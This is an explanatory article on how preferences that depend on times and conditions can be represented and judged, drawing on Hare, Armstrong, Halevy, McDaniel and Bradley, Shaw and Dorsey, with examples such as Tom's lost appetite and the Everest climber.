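# Time-indexed and context-dependent preferences in AI alignment and decision theory

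## What does it mean for a preference to depend on a time or a condition?

A time-indexed preference mentions a time, as when someone wants a parcel to arrive by Friday or wants quiet between ten at night and seven in the morning. A context-dependent preference mentions a condition, as when someone wants an umbrella if it rains. Many everyday preferences take one of these forms, and people's preferences also change as they grow older, move house or get bored. Philosophers are interested because, on some theories of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, and a theory of this kind needs to specify when the person must want something and when they must get it. Economists and decision theorists ask whether a plan that looks best today will still look best given tomorrow's preferences. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems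 act as people intend, face both problems when a system acts on a person's wishes over days or years.

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, and a preference is wanting one thing more than another. The agent is whoever acts on the desire or preference, whether that is the person who has it, another person or an AI system.

### Three times

On Monday Anna asks her neighbour to water her tomatoes from Thursday to Sunday, while she is away. She gives him a key that he may use from Wednesday until she returns on Sunday night. The time of holding is the period when she wants the tomatoes watered, which includes Monday. The time of the object is the period when what she wants should happen, here Thursday to Sunday. The time of authority is the period when the neighbour may act for her, here Wednesday to Sunday night.

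Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If Anna decides on Friday to dig up the bed, her desire ends, but the neighbour still has the key and some watering days remain. If he has to give the key back on Saturday, his authority ends while she still wants the plants watered on Sunday. On Wednesday he may sensibly go in and test the hose, although watering the plants that day wouldn't count as what she asked for. Authority is easy to overlook because it hardly arises until someone acts on another person's wishes.

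Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish between when a person has a desire and when it has to be satisfied. "I want coffee this morning" may mean that the speaker has a craving that will be gone by noon, or that they want coffee before noon, perhaps because a guest is coming at eleven. Coffee at two o'clock is too late in the first case because the craving has passed, and in the second because it misses the desire's time window, the period in which an event must happen to count towards satisfying the desire.

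### Hare's classification

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare classified preferences by when a person holds them and what time they are about. A now-for-now preference is held now about the present, such as a hungry person's preference for eating. A now-for-then preference is held now about a later time. A then-for-then preference will be held at that later time, about that time. Someone who today wants to spend retirement by the sea has a now-for-then preference. If at seventy the same person wants to stay in the city, that then-for-then preference conflicts with the earlier one.

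A preference held now can be about the future or the past. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen calls the first kind now-for-future preferences, such as wanting a doctor to tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment, and the second kind now-for-past preferences, such as wishing one had not spent all one's money on the lottery yesterday. "Now" can be a period as well as an instant. The label for a preference changes as time passes. Suppose a person wants to give money to Oxfam later, even if they have become too selfish to want to by then. Today that is a now-for-future preference. When the day for giving arrives, it is a past-for-now preference, though its content has not changed.

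*Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno, 2025) uses a grid from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, in which the rows give the time when a preference is held and the columns give the time of its object. Moreno fills the grid with Thomas Nagel's case of a person who favours adventure when young and quiet when old, and gets each in turn.

| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self's attitude | +10 | −5 |
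| Old self's attitude | −3 | +7 |

From the young self's standpoint, the +10 is a now-for-now preference, the +7 is then-for-then, and the −5 is now-for-then, since it measures the young self's distaste for the quiet decades ahead. The −3 measures the old self's attitude when looking back on youth.

Moreno gives a reason not to fill every cell automatically. Suppose a young person loves grapes and knows that she will dislike them in old age. Asked about eating grapes at eighty, she may rate them highly, but probably only in the sense that she would enjoy them if she had them now. She does not care whether her older self eats grapes. Moreno calls such an attitude merely counterfactual. If it is the only attitude she has, the cell for "young self, old age" is empty, and the two selves do not disagree about what she should eat at eighty. Many apparent conflicts across a lifetime may be of this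 kind, which is worth checking before trying to resolve them.

Hare wanted the classification for a moral theory that weighs everyone's preferences, and he was not quite settled on how to treat now-for-then preferences. He inclined to think that a full account would give weight to all preferences. But he also proposed a requirement of prudence, which Hajdin (1990) quotes in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, that people should always have an overriding present preference for maximising the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. Anyone who met this requirement would let the wish to stay in the city override the seaside plan. Hajdin remarks that this move can easily look ad hoc.

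### Conditional and hypothetical preferences

A conditional preference is one a person has now about what should happen if some condition holds. A hypothetical preference is one the person would have if the condition held, whatever they want now. For example, a man who has given up gambling may want his friend to take his wallet if he ever walks into a casino, even though he would want to keep it once inside. The first preference is conditional and the second is hypothetical.

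Hare thought that people who fully grasp a hypothetical case cannot have a preference about it now that differs from the one they would have in it. His argument uses a principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard later named Conditional Reflection. As Rabinowicz (2009) states it in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, people who fully know what they would want in an imagined situation must already have a preference about that situation with the same direction and strength. Hare considered this a conceptual truth, because to think of the person in the imagined case as "I" is already to side with what that person wants. Rabinowicz doubts it. Knowing that I would want to cause pain if I had a sadistic disposition does not make me want to cause pain in the event that I become a sadist. He suggests that the principle needs qualifying, and that it may work better as a requirement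 of rationality for people who are well integrated and trust their own judgment. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, is ambivalent about the principle because he is unsure whether people can step back from their preferences and judge them in the way this objection assumes.

The sadist example seems to play the same role in me-or-you cases as the gambler example does in ordinary life. Both show that a prediction of what someone would want in a given case is not yet evidence of what they now want for that case.

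Conditional preferences also clash less often than they seem to. Wanting an umbrella if it rains does not conflict with wanting sunglasses if it shines. In Rabinowicz's example, a teacher would like to cycle to a meeting, with strength 4, while two waiting students want him to drive, with strengths 3 and 2. If he imagines himself in each student's place and accepts Conditional Reflection, he acquires two new preferences against cycling. But each concerns a situation in which he is that student, so cycling in his actual situation frustrates neither. Rabinowicz treats this as a gap in Hare's argument, which needed the preferences to conflict so that the teacher could weigh them against each other.

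Conditions that mention a desire need particular care because they can be read in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* discusses two pieces of advice: if you want to get drunk every evening, you should work in a bar; and if you want to get drunk every evening, you shouldn't. Both can be right, because getting drunk is the goal in the first, with the bar job as the means, while the desire in the second is a fact about you and a warning sign. An agent instructed "if she wants a drink, take her to the bar" has to know which kind of "if" is meant.

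Logicians have ways of writing such conditions down. Georg Henrik von Wright's logic of preference, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), includes a principle called amplification, under which preferring p to q means preferring p to q both when some further fact r holds and when it does not. By that standard, a person who likes apples on weekdays and oranges at weekends prefers neither fruit to the other. Each option has to include the day, so that the person prefers a weekday apple to a weekday orange and a weekend orange to a weekend apple. Computer scientists draw conditional preference networks for the same purpose, with a table for each feature of an outcome showing how the person ranks its possible values, given the features on which that ranking depends.

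In the study of choice, "context-dependent" can also mean dependent on the menu, the set of available options. Amartya Sen describes a diner who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson studied shoppers whose choice between two products changes when a third is offered. By contrast, a preference for an umbrella if it rains depends on the weather and can stay the same whatever other options are available. Menu dependence raises its own questions about rationality, separate from those about times and conditions.

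### A taste that varies and a preference that changes

The fruit example comes from Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher. Someone prefers apples during the week and oranges at weekends. It looks as though the preference changes every Saturday, but a single utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a score, can describe it. Let *h* be a complete history of the week, with one fruit a day, and let *s* score each day's fruit:

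*u*(*h*) = *s*(Monday's fruit, Monday) + … + *s*(Sunday's fruit, Sunday)

A person scores a week of fruit by giving 1 to an apple on a weekday, 1 to an orange on a weekend day, and 0 to anything else. Five apples followed by two oranges score 7, seven apples score 5, and seven oranges score 2. The person ranks these weeks in the same order on Friday as on Saturday, because the day is an input to the scoring function and the function itself does not change.

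Preference change requires two functions that rank the same histories differently. Suppose that on Friday a person gives 1 point to every apple, whatever the day, and on Saturday gives 1 point to every orange instead. Under Friday's function, a week of seven apples scores 7 and a mixed week of five apples and two oranges scores 5. Under Saturday's function, the same weeks score 0 and 2. The person's ranking has reversed, even though they have learned nothing new about either week.

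The two people could both eat an apple on Friday and an orange on Saturday, but they would shop differently. On Friday evening, the person with the stable taste buys oranges for the weekend, and the person whose preferences are about to change buys apples.

Armstrong complicates this with the case of someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to want apples again. This person also buys apples, but the mistake is in the forecast. The underlying preference may simply be to eat whatever tastes best on the day, and a function for it has to include the day's taste. Another buyer may want, today, to eat apples tomorrow regardless of tomorrow's taste. If both are reliably told that they will want oranges tomorrow, only the buyer who misjudged the taste will change the order.

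Such errors matter to anyone who tries to learn a person's preferences by asking. *One-step hypothetical preferences* points out that few of a person's preferences are present at any given moment; most come to mind only when a question prompts them. A single hypothetical question, such as "what would you like tomorrow?", prompts an answer, but the answer is partly a prediction and can be wrong. Armstrong considers this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over a period instead of at one moment. In theory, one moment could be enough if the person had a preference about preferences, such as a wish to be able to follow different tastes at different times. An agent would then know to serve Saturday's taste, but it would still have to find out what that taste is.

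Economists have a more general notation for this. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, gives a person a separate ranking of dated payments for each date of evaluation, and defines three properties that the fruit example, carried over from money, illustrates well:

- Time consistency: the ranking of two dated options stays the same when the date of evaluation changes. The stable fruit-eater passes, since Friday's and Saturday's rankings agree on what to eat on Saturday.
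- Stationarity: at a given date, the ranking stays the same when both options move equally far into the future. The fruit-eater fails, because on Friday an apple is better for today and an orange is better for tomorrow.
- Time invariance: the ranking depends only on how far off the options are from the date of evaluation. The fruit-eater fails again, wanting an apple "today" on Friday and an orange "today" on Saturday.

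Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. So a person who is time consistent but not stationary, like the fruit-eater, cannot be time invariant.

Some people are time consistent even though their preferences are not stationary. Halevy had first-year economics students choose between a payment of $10 or $100 and a slightly different sum a week later, and asked them again four or five weeks on. More than half were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. The other quarter treated an immediate payment differently from a distant one, yet kept to their earlier ranking when the date came. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a questionnaire on a single day would have missed the shift. Their preferences may not have changed in the strict sense. Halevy suggests an unforeseen need for cash as one cause, and a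 student who is suddenly short of money has learned something new.

A preference can also depend on what came before. In Armstrong's variant, boredom makes the person want oranges only after a week of apples, so scoring each day separately no longer works. The philosopher Schwarz gives a similar case in *Time consistency and stationarity*. You like a glass of wine now and then but not every day. You had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow and are certain to have some in nine days. You may then reasonably prefer wine to no wine today, but no wine to wine in ten days, and your later self will agree with both preferences. Schwarz concludes that the ranking has to cover whole histories, including the past. Comparing only "wine today" with "no wine today" leaves out whether you had wine yesterday, which can make a person with steady tastes look fickle.

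### Writing down a time window

A preference with a time window is one more function on histories. Let *p* be the wanted event, *a* and *b* the start and end of the window, and *v* the value of getting it:

*u*(*h*) = *v* if *p* happens in *h* at some time from *a* to *b*; otherwise *u*(*h*) = 0

If a parcel is worth 10 and must come between Monday and Friday, delivery on Saturday scores 0, the same as no delivery. Delivery on Tuesday or Thursday scores 10, because the formula has no discounting, which would give later deliveries less weight. The parcel only has to arrive "at some time" in that period, but a preference for quiet at night requires quiet "at every time from *a* to *b*", because one quiet minute would not be enough.

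Both *a* and *b* belong to the time of the object. The formula contains neither the time of holding nor the time of authority. The person can therefore hold the same function after Friday, still thinking that a Thursday delivery would have been good, and an agent's permission to chase the courier may end on Wednesday. To add a condition *c*, we can set the score to *v* if *c* holds and *p* happens within the window, and 0 otherwise. The condition can be that the person still wants the thing when the time comes, which makes the desire persistence-conditional. But this formula gives the same score of 0 to two rather different events, a birthday present that arrives after the party and a present that never comes because there was no party.

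## What becomes of a desire when its deadline passes or its condition fails?

Philosophers commonly treat a desire as a relation between a person and a proposition, which is either true or false. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls this the standard view. On this view, a desire that p is satisfied if p is true and frustrated otherwise. A desire to get a present at the party is therefore frustrated whether the present comes late or the party never happens.

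The best-known puzzle for this view concerns Tom, who wants to eat but stops wanting to before he gets any food. In one version of the story, he eats anyway to avoid offending his host. In the other, he goes to bed without eating. On the standard view, his desire to eat is satisfied in the first version and frustrated in the second. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, who raised the puzzle in 2008, thought both verdicts plainly wrong. Eating out of politeness doesn't give Tom what he wanted earlier, and going to bed without eating doesn't deprive him of it.

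Derek Parfit had already described desires of this kind as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". His example was wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to then. Other desires lack this condition, such as wanting one's estate to go to charity, which people want even though they will be dead by then and will want nothing.

### The condition as part of what is wanted

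One way to keep the standard view is to describe Tom's desire more carefully. Perhaps he wanted it to be true that he would eat at dinner time if he still wanted to then. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker 2024) reports that the philosopher David Boonin treats a similar case this way. For years Chris has wanted to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand his taste starts to change, and on the day he wants easy listening. If Chris's desire depended on its own persistence, he wanted it to be true that he would hear rock on his birthday if he still wanted to then.

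The answer then depends largely on what "if" means. On the simplest definition in logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Once Chris stops wanting rock, A is false, so the conditional is true and his desire is satisfied whatever his friends play. By the same reasoning, Tom satisfies his desire for food by losing his appetite, so a pill that removed his appetite would satisfy that desire as well as eating would.

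In *Conditional desires*, the linguist von Fintel starts from Robert Stalnaker's definition, which gives a different result. On this definition, "if A then B" is true when, among the situations where A is true, B holds in those most like the actual one. Chris's desire is satisfied if his friends would have played rock had he still wanted it, and frustrated if they would have played easy listening regardless. It seems strange for the desire to depend on what his friends would have done, given that Chris is happily listening to something else.

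Joining the two parts with "and" has a different problem. If Tom wanted both to keep wanting food and to eat, losing his appetite would frustrate his desire, and he would have had a reason to protect his appetite. Few people who want dinner want both things. Some desires do have this form, though. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) discusses someone who is said to want tea on condition that there is sugar. More plausibly, this person wants tea with sugar, so running out of sugar thwarts the desire.

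The table shows the verdict on Tom for each way of describing his desire, taking "if" in its simplest sense. The last row is McDaniel and Bradley's proposal.

| What Tom wants | Still wants to eat, and eats | Still wants to eat, and doesn't | Stops wanting to, but eats | Stops wanting to, and goes to bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To eat | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied | frustrated |
| That if he still wants to eat, he eats | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied | satisfied |
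| That he still wants to eat, and eats | satisfied | frustrated | frustrated | frustrated |
| To eat, on condition that he still wants to | satisfied | frustrated | cancelled | cancelled |

### Cancelled desires

McDaniel and Bradley think that every desire has two propositions as its content, an object and a condition. The object of Tom's desire is that he eats, and the condition is that he still wants to. If the condition holds, his desire is satisfied or frustrated in the usual way. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled, so it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. An unconditional desire has a trivial condition that always holds.

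They compare this to a conditional bet. If two people bet on a horse on the understanding that it runs, and the owner withdraws it, neither wins or loses. They also borrow from P. F. Strawson, who said the question of whether "the king of France is wise" is true doesn't arise, because there is no such king. A child's wish for Santa to have a nice Christmas fails in a similar way.

Changing the logic of "if" can give the same result instead. Von Fintel considers a three-valued conditional, which is true if A and B both hold, false if A holds without B, and neither true nor false if A doesn't hold. The cancelled status then belongs to the proposition Tom wants to be true, and his desire needs only one proposition. This requires giving up the assumption that every proposition is true or false.

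*Desires with Presuppositions* suggests that a utilitarian would give satisfied desires a positive value, frustrated desires a negative value, and cancelled desires none. This is enough to separate the two birthday presents. The earlier formula for a time window with a condition becomes:

*u*(*h*) = *v* if *c* holds and *p* happens at some time from *a* to *b*

*u*(*h*) = −*v* if *c* holds and *p* does not happen in that time

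*u*(*h*) = 0 if *c* does not hold

The late present now scores −*v* and the party that never happened scores 0. (The loss need not equal the gain; using *v* for both keeps the formula short.) The formula also gives an agent a reason to care whether *c* holds, which matters if the agent can affect it.

An outweighed desire can be mistaken for a cancelled one. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on its not having terrible consequences like a billion deaths. *Desires with Presuppositions* objects that a person who gives up Bob's happiness to save a billion people still wants Bob to be happy and will be sorry that he isn't, so the desire is outweighed rather than cancelled. Bradley agreed in a comment below the post. Under the post's test, a desire remains if going without its object is in some sense bad from the person's standpoint.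 Bob's unhappiness is bad in this way, but going without ice cream one no longer fancies is not.

Another question in the post is how a conditional desire differs from a mere preference. Someone stuck with a craving for chocolate may prefer having some to having none without desiring chocolate, even conditionally. Bradley answered that a desire is "warmer", more like an urge. According to a later comment, people with a conditional desire would rather have it satisfied than cancelled. That can't be true in general, because someone who wants an umbrella if it rains may still prefer a dry day to a wet day with an umbrella.

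McDaniel and Bradley recognised that the two-part account has a difficulty of its own with desires like Tom's. Tom wants to eat on condition that he still has this desire. But this desire is itself conditional, so a full statement of it would be that Tom wants to eat, on condition that he wants to eat, on condition that he wants to eat, and so on without end. McDaniel and Bradley responded with a more complicated analysis, and Shaw counts the complication against them. Shaw also mentions a proposal that might help the standard view, on which Tom wants to eat so long as he still has this very desire. The desire then refers to itself directly, just as the words "this ticket" printed on a ticket refer to that ticket.

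For many dated desires, it would probably be enough to require that the person wants the thing when the time comes. Parfit's swimmer, whom later writers call Derek, could want to swim at moonrise provided that he then wants to swim straight away. A desire to swim straight away has no time to lapse, so it needs no condition of its own, and Derek's earlier desire can refer to it without starting a regress. This changes the original condition slightly, because the same desire no longer has to last all evening. If Derek loses interest over dinner but is keen again at moonrise, a friend who had agreed to call for him should still call, which is presumably what Derek meant.

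### Two defences of the standard view

Shaw thinks the puzzle about Tom comes from an ambiguity in "satisfied". "Tom's desire" can refer to what he desires or to his state of desiring it. What he desires is satisfied when it comes true. His state of desiring is satisfied in one sense when its content is true, as a belief's can be, and in another when it ends in the normal way, as hunger ends through eating. Someone with an insatiable desire to eat can satisfy it in the first sense by eating, but the desire continues. A pill that removes the desire ends it, but not in the normal way. Wittgenstein made a related point against Bertrand Russell, that if a punch in the stomach takes away my wish for an apple, it doesn't follow that I wanted the punch.

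When Tom eats to please his host, what he wanted comes true, but eating doesn't end his hunger, because his hunger is already over. His desire is therefore satisfied in the sense that what he wanted came true, but not in the sense that eating ended the desire. These two claims are consistent, so no new theory is needed to reconcile them.

Shaw's treatment of the other version is less convincing. If Tom loses his appetite and goes to bed, his hunger has not ended in the normal way, so in that sense it was unsatisfied. If "frustrated" just means "not satisfied", Shaw has to reject the intuition that Tom's desire was not frustrated. If it means something narrower, such as Tom feeling thwarted, he recommends rewording the standard view to say "not satisfied" instead. Neither option does much to explain why it seems not to matter that Tom's earlier desire went unsatisfied when he went to bed.

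The idea of a desire ending normally was also designed for appetites, and Chris's birthday plan is not an appetite. For other desires, Shaw relies on how we talk about desires being satisfied. Suppose Tom wants David Bowie's song *Heroes* played at Alice's funeral, drops the idea on learning that she hated Bowie, and then hears it played by accident. Shaw argues that since Tom's state of desiring is gone, "Tom's desire is satisfied" can only mean that the song was played, so the sentence is true. He concludes only that cases like Tom's do not force anyone to adopt McDaniel and Bradley's theory, which might still be worth having for the other puzzles it solves.

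Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, accepts the verdicts that McDaniel and Bradley reject. If Derek no longer wants to swim at moonrise, his earlier desire is frustrated if he doesn't swim and satisfied if he ends up in the river with friends anyway. She argues that these verdicts sound wrong because we confuse semantic satisfaction, which depends on whether the content of the desire is true, with what she calls agent satisfaction, which is what the person who had the desire feels. Derek can't feel frustrated about a swim he no longer wants, but his past desire can still be frustrated. So can the forgotten ambition of a woman who wanted as a girl to be an actress and never became one.

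Farokhi Kakesh has good reasons for not using feelings to determine whether a desire is satisfied. A fan's team may win the World Cup without the fan finding out, and a blindfolded person may enjoy what they wrongly believe is chocolate cake. When an experience matters, she includes it in the content of the desire. In a case she takes from the philosopher Ingmar Persson, a man wants to sign an insurance policy to calm his nerves, then signs it without noticing. His desire is frustrated because he wanted to sign it knowingly. Unlike Shaw's idea of normal ending, her distinction applies to every kind of desire.

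It helps less when the condition doesn't concern the person's state of mind. Suppose Anna is away for the weekend and wants her tomatoes watered on Sunday if it hasn't rained. In one case it rains, so her neighbour leaves them alone. In the other it stays dry and her neighbour forgets them. If Anna never finds out, she feels the same in both cases, but only in the second has her neighbour failed to do what she wanted. A defender of the standard view can include the condition about rain in the content of her desire. If "if" is read in its simplest sense, her desire is then satisfied when it rains. One such case is harmless, but a person with a thousand wishes for emergencies that never happen would have a thousand satisfied desires. It seems better to call those desires cancelled, even if Shaw is right that Tom's case alone doesn't require it.

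Shaw also doubts that the phrase "conditional on its own persistence" identifies a special kind of content. On one reading, it applies to every desire, since nothing is desired unless someone desires it. He suggests that these desires are distinctive because they stop giving anyone a reason to act once they are past, whereas a dead person's wish for a certain song at the funeral still gives the executor a reason to play it. Whether lost desires affect a person's welfare is a further dispute.

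### Deadlines and conditions

In a desire for "coffee before three", the deadline is part of what the person wants. If no coffee has come by three, the desire is frustrated, and a cup at four doesn't change that, even if the person would still enjoy it. A desire for "coffee if I am still tired" is conditional on tiredness. If the tiredness passes at half past two, the desire is cancelled, and whether coffee comes after that makes no difference to it.

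In one case the person wanted coffee but went without it for the whole time it could have been useful, and in the other they stopped needing it. By four o'clock the two cases can look the same, because there is no coffee and the person isn't asking for any. An agent that looks only at what the person wants at four can't tell which happened.

A desire can have both a deadline and a condition. Suppose someone wants coffee before three if they are still tired. The desire is cancelled if they perk up at once, and frustrated if they stay tired all afternoon and no coffee comes. The case is harder if they are tired from one o'clock until half past two, while a colleague who has agreed to bring coffee keeps putting it off. Calling that desire cancelled would excuse the colleague too easily. The condition on Derek's swim can be checked at a definite moment, moonrise, but cravings and tiredness often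 have no such moment; Shaw remarks that there is no particular time at which Tom wants to eat. It is probably sensible to say that the person wanted coffee for an hour and a half and didn't get it, and that only the rest of the desire was cancelled.

A deadline can also serve as a condition. Suppose a cook tells a fishmonger, "I want the fish only if you can get it here by noon; otherwise I'll do chicken." If the fishmonger says it can't be done, the desire is cancelled. If the fishmonger could have managed it but the van set off late, the desire is frustrated. In the cook's sentence, "by noon" concerns what the fishmonger is able to do, whereas in "I want the fish by noon" it is part of what the cook wants.

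Something wanted by a deadline may or may not still be worth having after it passes. Someone who wanted coffee before three may also like coffee in general, and a cup at four could satisfy that general desire. But a cook who has already put chicken in the oven may have no use for fish that arrives late.

### What a request leaves open

Everyday requests seldom make clear which of these a speaker means. Von Fintel distinguishes three ways in which "if" and "want" combine. "If I have three cups of coffee, I will want to work all night" predicts a later desire. "We want the light to go on if the door is opened" expresses a present desire for a conditional to be true. The third kind expresses a present desire about which outcome is best among those where the condition holds, as when a football fan wants Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League but, if they don't, wants Barcelona to. Wanting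 a conditional to be true doesn't capture this, because Dortmund win in the outcomes the fan likes best, and those outcomes don't determine who would have won otherwise.

The first kind reports a hypothetical preference, and the other two report conditional ones. "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me" must report a conditional preference, since the zombie would probably not want to be shot.

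Requests also leave out details that nobody thought to mention. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who says she wants to drink milk. The only milk in the fridge is spoiled, and she leaves it there. They argue that people are disposed to do what they think will satisfy their desires. If drinking any milk would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but she isn't. So she wants to drink milk, but only some ways of drinking it will satisfy her.

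One might reply that Millie is disposed to drink it but her wish not to be sick holds her back. They answer with Trina, who wants a tree planted by the end of the day to hide her neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. She believes that the only trees she can get today are bonsais, which are too small to hide it. She has no opposing desire, since a bonsai would cost her nothing and wouldn't bother her, but she still makes no effort to get one. As worded, her desire specifies a deadline but no height, so a bonsai planted at five o'clock would satisfy it.

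Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that the standard view is false, because "Trina wants a tree planted" is true and yet a planted tree may not satisfy her. They also deny that Millie was speaking loosely. A woman who lives just outside Paris but says she lives in Paris has to take it back when pressed, whereas Millie can admit that she wants fresh milk without taking back that she wants milk. Farokhi Kakesh reads a similar case differently. Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living room, and his mother gives him one to hang on the wall. Farokhi Kakesh argues that the content of his desire was specific all along and his sentence left some of it out. The two accounts differ on where the missing detail belongs, but on both, a helper who goes only by the words can bring the wrong thing.

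Asking more questions helps up to a point. Farokhi Kakesh imagines asking Jamie about a stolen rug, then about one that gives his family a fatal skin disease, and notes that the conversation could go on indefinitely. For times and conditions, it helps quite a lot to ask whether coffee at four would do and whether the person would mind going without if they were no longer tired. People may not have an answer ready. In *Theorizing about desire* (2008), the philosopher Liz Harman suggests that a child who wants to be a fireman has an unconditional desire but hasn't thought it through, because the child takes for granted that the adult will want the same. The post's author prefers to call the desire conditional, since this neatly explains why nothing is lost if the adult becomes something else. But not every lasting ambition is conditional in this way. Asker gives the example of wanting to remain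 a Buddhist in old age, even if one no longer wants to be a Buddhist by then.

What people accept afterwards is also uncertain evidence of what they originally wanted. Suppose Jamie's partner brings home a living-room rug in a different pattern from the one Jamie wanted, and Jamie is pleased with it. Farokhi Kakesh thinks that in such cases the person has usually compromised: the first desire is frustrated, and a new, less demanding one is satisfied. But Jamie may also have been wrong about how particular he was. Similarly, someone who asked for coffee before three and cheerfully drinks it at four may have compromised, or may have been wrong about needing it by three. Four o'clock would be good enough tomorrow only if they had been wrong.

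## Is there reason to satisfy a desire the person no longer has?

*Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (Dorsey, 2011) considers a man who, on 12 January 2010, wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. In 2011 he comes to hate the idea, but in 2012 circumstances force him to climb the mountain anyway. Dorsey asks whether the climb benefits him and, if so, when.

If he wanted to climb only if he still wanted to in 2012, his desire is cancelled and climbing would not satisfy it. So assume that he wanted to climb regardless of how he might feel later, like the person who wants to remain a Buddhist in old age. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) that personal ideals are typically unconditional in this way.

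The climb is a problem mainly for desire-satisfaction theories, which equate well-being with getting what one wants. Two ideas make these theories attractive, and they favor different answers here. The first is that nothing can be good for people if it doesn't appeal to them at all. The philosopher Peter Railton called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The second is that events people never experience can affect how well their lives go. A patient who wants the truth from her doctor seems worse off if he lies to her, even if she never finds out. Because the man hates climbing, the first idea makes it hard to say that the climb is good for him. But if satisfying a desire can benefit him without his noticing, perhaps it can also benefit him after he has lost the desire.

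### When does a satisfied desire benefit someone?

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, asks when a person benefits from a satisfied desire and calls this the timing question. The most natural answer is the time-of-object view, on which people benefit when what they want happens. If someone wants a productive week and gets one, they benefit throughout the week, not just on the morning when they wanted it. Ben Bradley's example of a pianist, Kate, supports this view. She gives up her evenings in September to practise and plays superbly in a concert at the end of the month. At the concert we might say that her work is benefiting her now, but it would be strange to say that the concert is making her better off in early September.

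The view has a much less natural result for the climber, who would benefit on the mountain while hating it. It also implies that people can benefit when they don't exist, for instance from a funeral they wanted. Choo reports that the philosopher H. E. Baber defends the view and accepts this implication.

Dorsey prefers the time-of-desire view, on which something benefits people at every time they want it, whenever it happens. The climb in 2012 makes the man better off in 2010 and for as much of 2011 as he still wanted it, and no later. So he never benefits from the climb at a time when it doesn't appeal to him. Dorsey says Kate did make sacrifices in September, because she gave up films and dinners she wanted. Whether the month was worse for her overall depends on whether she wanted those things more than she wanted to play well.

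Many people will object that nobody can benefit in 2010 from something that hasn't happened yet. Donald Bruckner defends a view like the one they reject in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, and compares the earlier benefit to a shooting, which becomes a killing only if the victim later dies. He argues that if Eve wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, then it is already true in 2025 that she will get what she wants. Choo replies that it was also true in 1999 that she would one day want this and get it, and it would be absurd to say that her desire was satisfied then. Dorsey could answer that Eve had no such desire in 1999, so nothing could benefit her by satisfying it. But this doesn't address Choo's other worry, that in 2025 Eve is still waiting for what she wants.

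Concurrentism avoids both problems by requiring the desire and its object to overlap in time. Chris Heathwood, whom Dorsey quotes, says that if he wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer wants it, his desire was not satisfied. On this view the Everest climb never benefits the climber. Choo's example of Gary is a better test, because the climber's misery may influence our judgment of the Everest case. At twenty-one Gary loves Japanese culture, wants to live in Japan and joins a Japanese company hoping to go there. By thirty he has lost interest, though he has nothing against the country. The company then posts him there for two years. It seems implausible that living in Japan is good for him just because he once wanted it.

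Bradley complains that concurrentism makes desires about the future irrelevant to well-being. This is only partly true of Heathwood's version. Someone who wants all week to go to a concert on Saturday, and still wants to be there when it starts, benefits on Saturday. But a wish about one's own funeral or one's past can never count. Choo describes Helen, who sang karaoke as a student without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty, although he admits that not everyone he asked shares his intuitions about Helen and Gary.

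Dorsey's main objection to concurrentism is that desire theorists already let people benefit from events they never experience, so it seems arbitrary to exclude events that happen at another time. Choo compares distance in time to physical distance. If he is in Singapore and his wife cheats on him on the moon, that is still bad for him. The comparison works less well for Gary, who at thirty no longer cares whether he lives in Japan, because the husband in Singapore still cares what his wife does. Dorsey's objection is harder to answer for a funeral wish that the person kept until death.

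A concurrentist could give up the idea that unnoticed events benefit people. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Forrester holds that people benefit only if they are aware that they are getting what they want while they still want it. This removes the arbitrariness, but then the doctor's lie no longer counts as bad for the patient in itself. Dorsey mentions a milder view, that satisfying a lost desire still benefits the person but at no particular time. He rejects it because too many benefits would then lack a specific time.

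Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, distinguishes Strong Concurrentism, which counts only desires about the present, from Weak Concurrentism, which also counts desires about the past and future. The weak version is probably best understood as requiring the desired proposition to be true while the person desires it, even if the event it describes happens at another time. If the man climbs Everest in 2012, it was already true in 2010, while he wanted to climb it, that he would. His desire therefore adds to his lifetime welfare, even though he later loses that desire.

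Sarch supports the weak version with a case from Phil Bricker. A man achieves every goal he set himself when young, then looks back in old age with disgust and wishes he had spent his youth differently. If desires determine well-being, his life seems to have gone worse than it would have without the regret, but the regret doesn't count under Strong Concurrentism because it is about the past.

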